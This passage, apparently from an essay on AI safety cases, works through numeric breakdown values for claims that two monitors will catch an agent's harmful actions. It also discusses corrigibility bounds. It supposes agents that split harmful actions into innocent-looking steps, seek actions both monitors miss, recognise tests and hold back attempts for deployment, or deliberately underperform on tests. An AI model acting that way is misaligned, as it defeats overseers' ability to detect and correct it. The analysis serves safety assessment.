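Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent will get a harmful action past its monitors at most once per 100,000 tasks. In 3,000 test tasks, the agent attempted no harmful action, which supports a limit of one attempt per 1,000 tasks if the tasks are independent. Two monitors each miss 1 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the expected rate of missed attempts is

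0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million tasks. The claim allows 100 times as many, so it has a margin of 100. A developer who claimed one in ten million would have no margin at all.

Let D be the factor by which correlated tests understate the attempt rate. Let c be the rate at which both monitors miss, divided by the product of their separate miss rates. The true rate is then D × c in ten million, and the claim holds as long as

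D × c ≤ 100

The two assumptions therefore share one margin:

| D | Attempts per 1,000 tasks | Largest c | Correlation between misses | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 6.8 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 0.14 | 85% |
| 30 | 30 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 99% |

In the first row, the claim holds even if the monitors always fail together, because a single monitor would be enough. The second monitor matters only if the true attempt rate is higher than the rate estimated from the tests.

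If the 3,000 tasks fall into 100 groups of 30, like the robot's street scenes, the design effect gives D = 6.8 at a correlation of 0.2 and D = 30 at a correlation of 1. The developer has no failures from which to estimate the correlation, and figures from other fields vary widely. In the 58 cluster trials for which Wu and colleagues found a measured correlation within groups, the median was 0.02 and the maximum was 0.59. With groups of 30, these correlations would give D = 1.6 and D = 18.

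Evidence about c is easier to collect. At D = 6.8, the monitors may both miss at most 0.147 percent of harmful actions. Testing about 2,050 harmful actions without a joint miss would support this limit with 95 percent confidence. Monitors that miss independently would pass this test about 81 percent of the time. The test would provide little evidence about an adversary who looks for actions that both monitors miss.

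Correlations from other AI systems are a poor substitute for this test, but they give some reason for concern. A correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges, would give c ≈ 40, and the claim would still hold at D = 1 but not at D = 6.8. But those judges made far more errors than these monitors, so the same correlation may not apply.

The completed format would look like this, with each breakdown value assuming that the other assumptions hold:

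| | Test tasks are independent | Monitors miss independently | Real attempts resemble tested ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter (no violation) | D (1) | c (1) | None |
| Missed attempts per 10 million tasks | D | c | Unknown |
| Breakdown value | Just above 100 | None, since c cannot exceed 100 | None |
| Evidence | D ≈ 6.8 if the correlation within groups is 0.2 | c below 14.7 if 2,050 test actions produce no joint miss | Judgement of the testers |
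| Event that voids the claim | Monitors flag more than 7 attempts per 1,000 tasks | An audit of 1,000 random tasks finds an attempt that both monitors missed | An attempt of a kind absent from the tests |

The audit is a useful trigger because, if the claim is true, there is at most about a 1 percent chance that it would find such an attempt. The audit needs a way to recognise harmful actions without relying on the two monitors.

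The last column has no number because real attempts could differ from tested ones in many ways, and tests can't show which differences matter. For example, an agent might spread a harmful action over several steps that each look harmless. If real attempts were hard enough to raise each monitor's miss rate from 1 to 10 percent, the joint miss rate under independence would rise a hundredfold and use up the margin. The developer should state the assumption that real attempts resemble tested ones as prominently as the assumptions with numbers, because readers might otherwise conclude that D and c cover all the uncertainty.

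A safety claim should report sampling error separately. If the attempt rate and the two miss rates are each below their stated limits with 95 percent confidence, all three are below their limits with at least 85 percent confidence.

### Checking every disputed model

When experts disagree about a few specific assumptions, a developer can calculate the result under each. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) does this for predictions that can change when people change their circumstances or behaviour. It measures responsiveness, the probability that a feasible change leads to a chosen output, such as loan approval. An interaction model specifies which changes are feasible and what else they affect.

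Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, and three analysts disagree about how much the applicant's income and savings could change. Under their three models, 0, 0.4 and 6 percent of the reachable combinations lead to approval. If the bank considers anyone below 1 percent to be permanently shut out, the minimum of 0 is below the threshold, so this harm is possible, but the maximum of 6 percent is above it, so the harm depends on which model is right. If all three values were below 1 percent, the analysts would not need to settle their disagreement. For a single model, if 299 randomly sampled reachable combinations include no approvals, the analysts can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below 1 percent.

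Cheon and colleagues also relax one constraint at a time and measure how much responsiveness changes, which identifies the assumption that matters most. A developer could do the same for monitors by calculating the rate of missed attempts under each assumption about how the monitors fail and reporting the highest rate.

This avoids choosing a parameter but covers only the models on the list. Cheon and colleagues' sampling method also treats features as separate unless the interaction model links them. If every analyst overlooks that higher income usually brings higher savings, all three models will contain the same mistake, and their agreement will be misleading.

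### Guarantees with explicit error terms

A theorem's guarantee can also include a term for the size of a violation, such as the misspecification bias for factored models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an example for corrigibility, the property that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent scores its behaviour on five separate goals: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals' weights decrease in that order so that the task cannot outweigh the safety goals.

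For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent fails to wait for approval, lies or has an irreversible effect:

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

ε_ctrl measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible plan, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned scores. C depends on the gaps between the weights. With C = 0.2 and perfect planning (ε_ctrl = 0), a tolerated failure probability of 1 percent gives a breakdown value of ε_model = 0.01/(0.2 × 4) = 0.0125. Readers with a different tolerance can substitute it for 0.01.

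The paper's abstract describes the error term, ε_model, as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose the learned score is right in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely histories and wrong by 1 in the other. The mean-squared error is 0.0001, but ε_model is 1, and the bound on failure rises to 80 percent. Ordinary testing measures average errors, so it can't establish a limit that holds in every history.

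Nayebi's theorem for several decisions in a row covers only agents with almost no concern for the future. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the other three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. At γ = 1/9, an outcome two steps ahead counts about 1 percent as much as an immediate one.

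A reader can find this limit only because the theorem states its margins. Someone told only that the agent is "provably corrigible" would miss it. Nayebi also notes that the guarantee would no longer hold if an adversary overwrote the agent's goals. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent modified in this way, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

### Bounds that need no independence

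Sometimes a developer can remove an assumption instead of reporting how far it can be violated before the claim fails. In the worked example, 3,000 independent test tasks would confirm the limit of one attempt per 1,000. A single monitor that misses 1 percent of attempts would then be enough to support the claim, regardless of how the two monitors' misses are related. Replacing the groups of similar tasks with independent ones may therefore be a better use of money than proving that the monitors fail independently.

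The developer could also test the agent and both monitors together. About 300,000 independent tasks without a missed attempt would support the claim without D, c or separate miss rates. That is 100 times as many tasks, and the developer would need another way to find attempts the monitors missed. The tasks would still have to resemble those in deployment.

### Objections to breakdown values

As with the delivery robot, separate breakdown values can hide the effect of several violations at once. For the two monitors, D = 15 and c = 15 are each far below 100, but together they raise the rate to 225 in ten million. The problem gets worse with more assumptions. A claim with a margin of 100 that depended on ten such factors would fail if every factor were 1.6, because 1.6¹⁰ is about 110.

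A developer can report which combinations of errors in its assumptions a claim can tolerate, as a breakdown frontier does for two assumptions. A longer list can be summarised by the factor by which all the assumptions can be wrong at once, which is 10 for two assumptions and about 1.6 for ten. E9(R1) leaves joint analyses to case-by-case judgement, but AI safety claims should probably include them routinely, since one cause can violate several assumptions. For example, an agent that recognises tests might attempt less harm in them and also save its best-hidden attempts for deployment.

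Developers could also choose a parameter that makes a claim look robust. At D = 6.8, a developer could report that the claim holds even if joint misses are almost 15 times as frequent as independence implies, or that it holds only if the correlation stays below 0.14. Both describe the same limit, but the first makes the claim sound more robust. The dispute over E-values shows that readers can be wrongly reassured by a large number when they have nothing to compare it with.

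The best protection is to agree on the parameters before the tests and publish the formula, so that readers can convert one measure into another. Outsiders should still be able to request further analyses. Fletcher and colleagues complain that some drug regulators have asked for a new measure of a treatment's effect after a trial and given it priority over the one agreed in advance. Their concern is reasonable, because companies need to know what evidence a regulator will accept, but a safety assessor who finds a weakness should not have to ignore it because the developer's plan left it out. As in medicine, the final document can list the later analyses and who requested them.

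The hardest objection to answer is that some assumptions have no natural scale. Nobody can say, for example, that real attempts are "twice as different" from tested ones as expected. A developer can instead calculate what share of cases could violate the assumption completely before the claim fails. If D and c are both 1, the claim fails once about 1 percent of real attempts are of a new kind that both monitors always miss. At D = 6.8, the limit is about 0.14 percent, or one attempt in 730. No test can measure the actual share in advance, but the limit shows how closely the assumption must hold.

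*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests making a comparative claim when a developer can't quantify a system's absolute safety but can show that it is at least as safe as an earlier version. If the same tests understate both versions' attempt rates by the same factor, the error cancels out in the comparison. The result is useful only if the earlier version was safe enough. A more capable model may also find kinds of attack that the older one never tried.

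Some assumptions concern a single fact, such as whether a model deliberately performs badly on tests. Such an assumption can't be reported as true in some share of cases, and experts may disagree widely about how likely it is to be true. The developer can then only state the assumption in words and report what can still be claimed without it. In the example, if the monitors might miss every real attempt, the remaining bound is one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, which is a hundred times the claimed limit. Even this bound assumes that the tests measured the attempt rate correctly.
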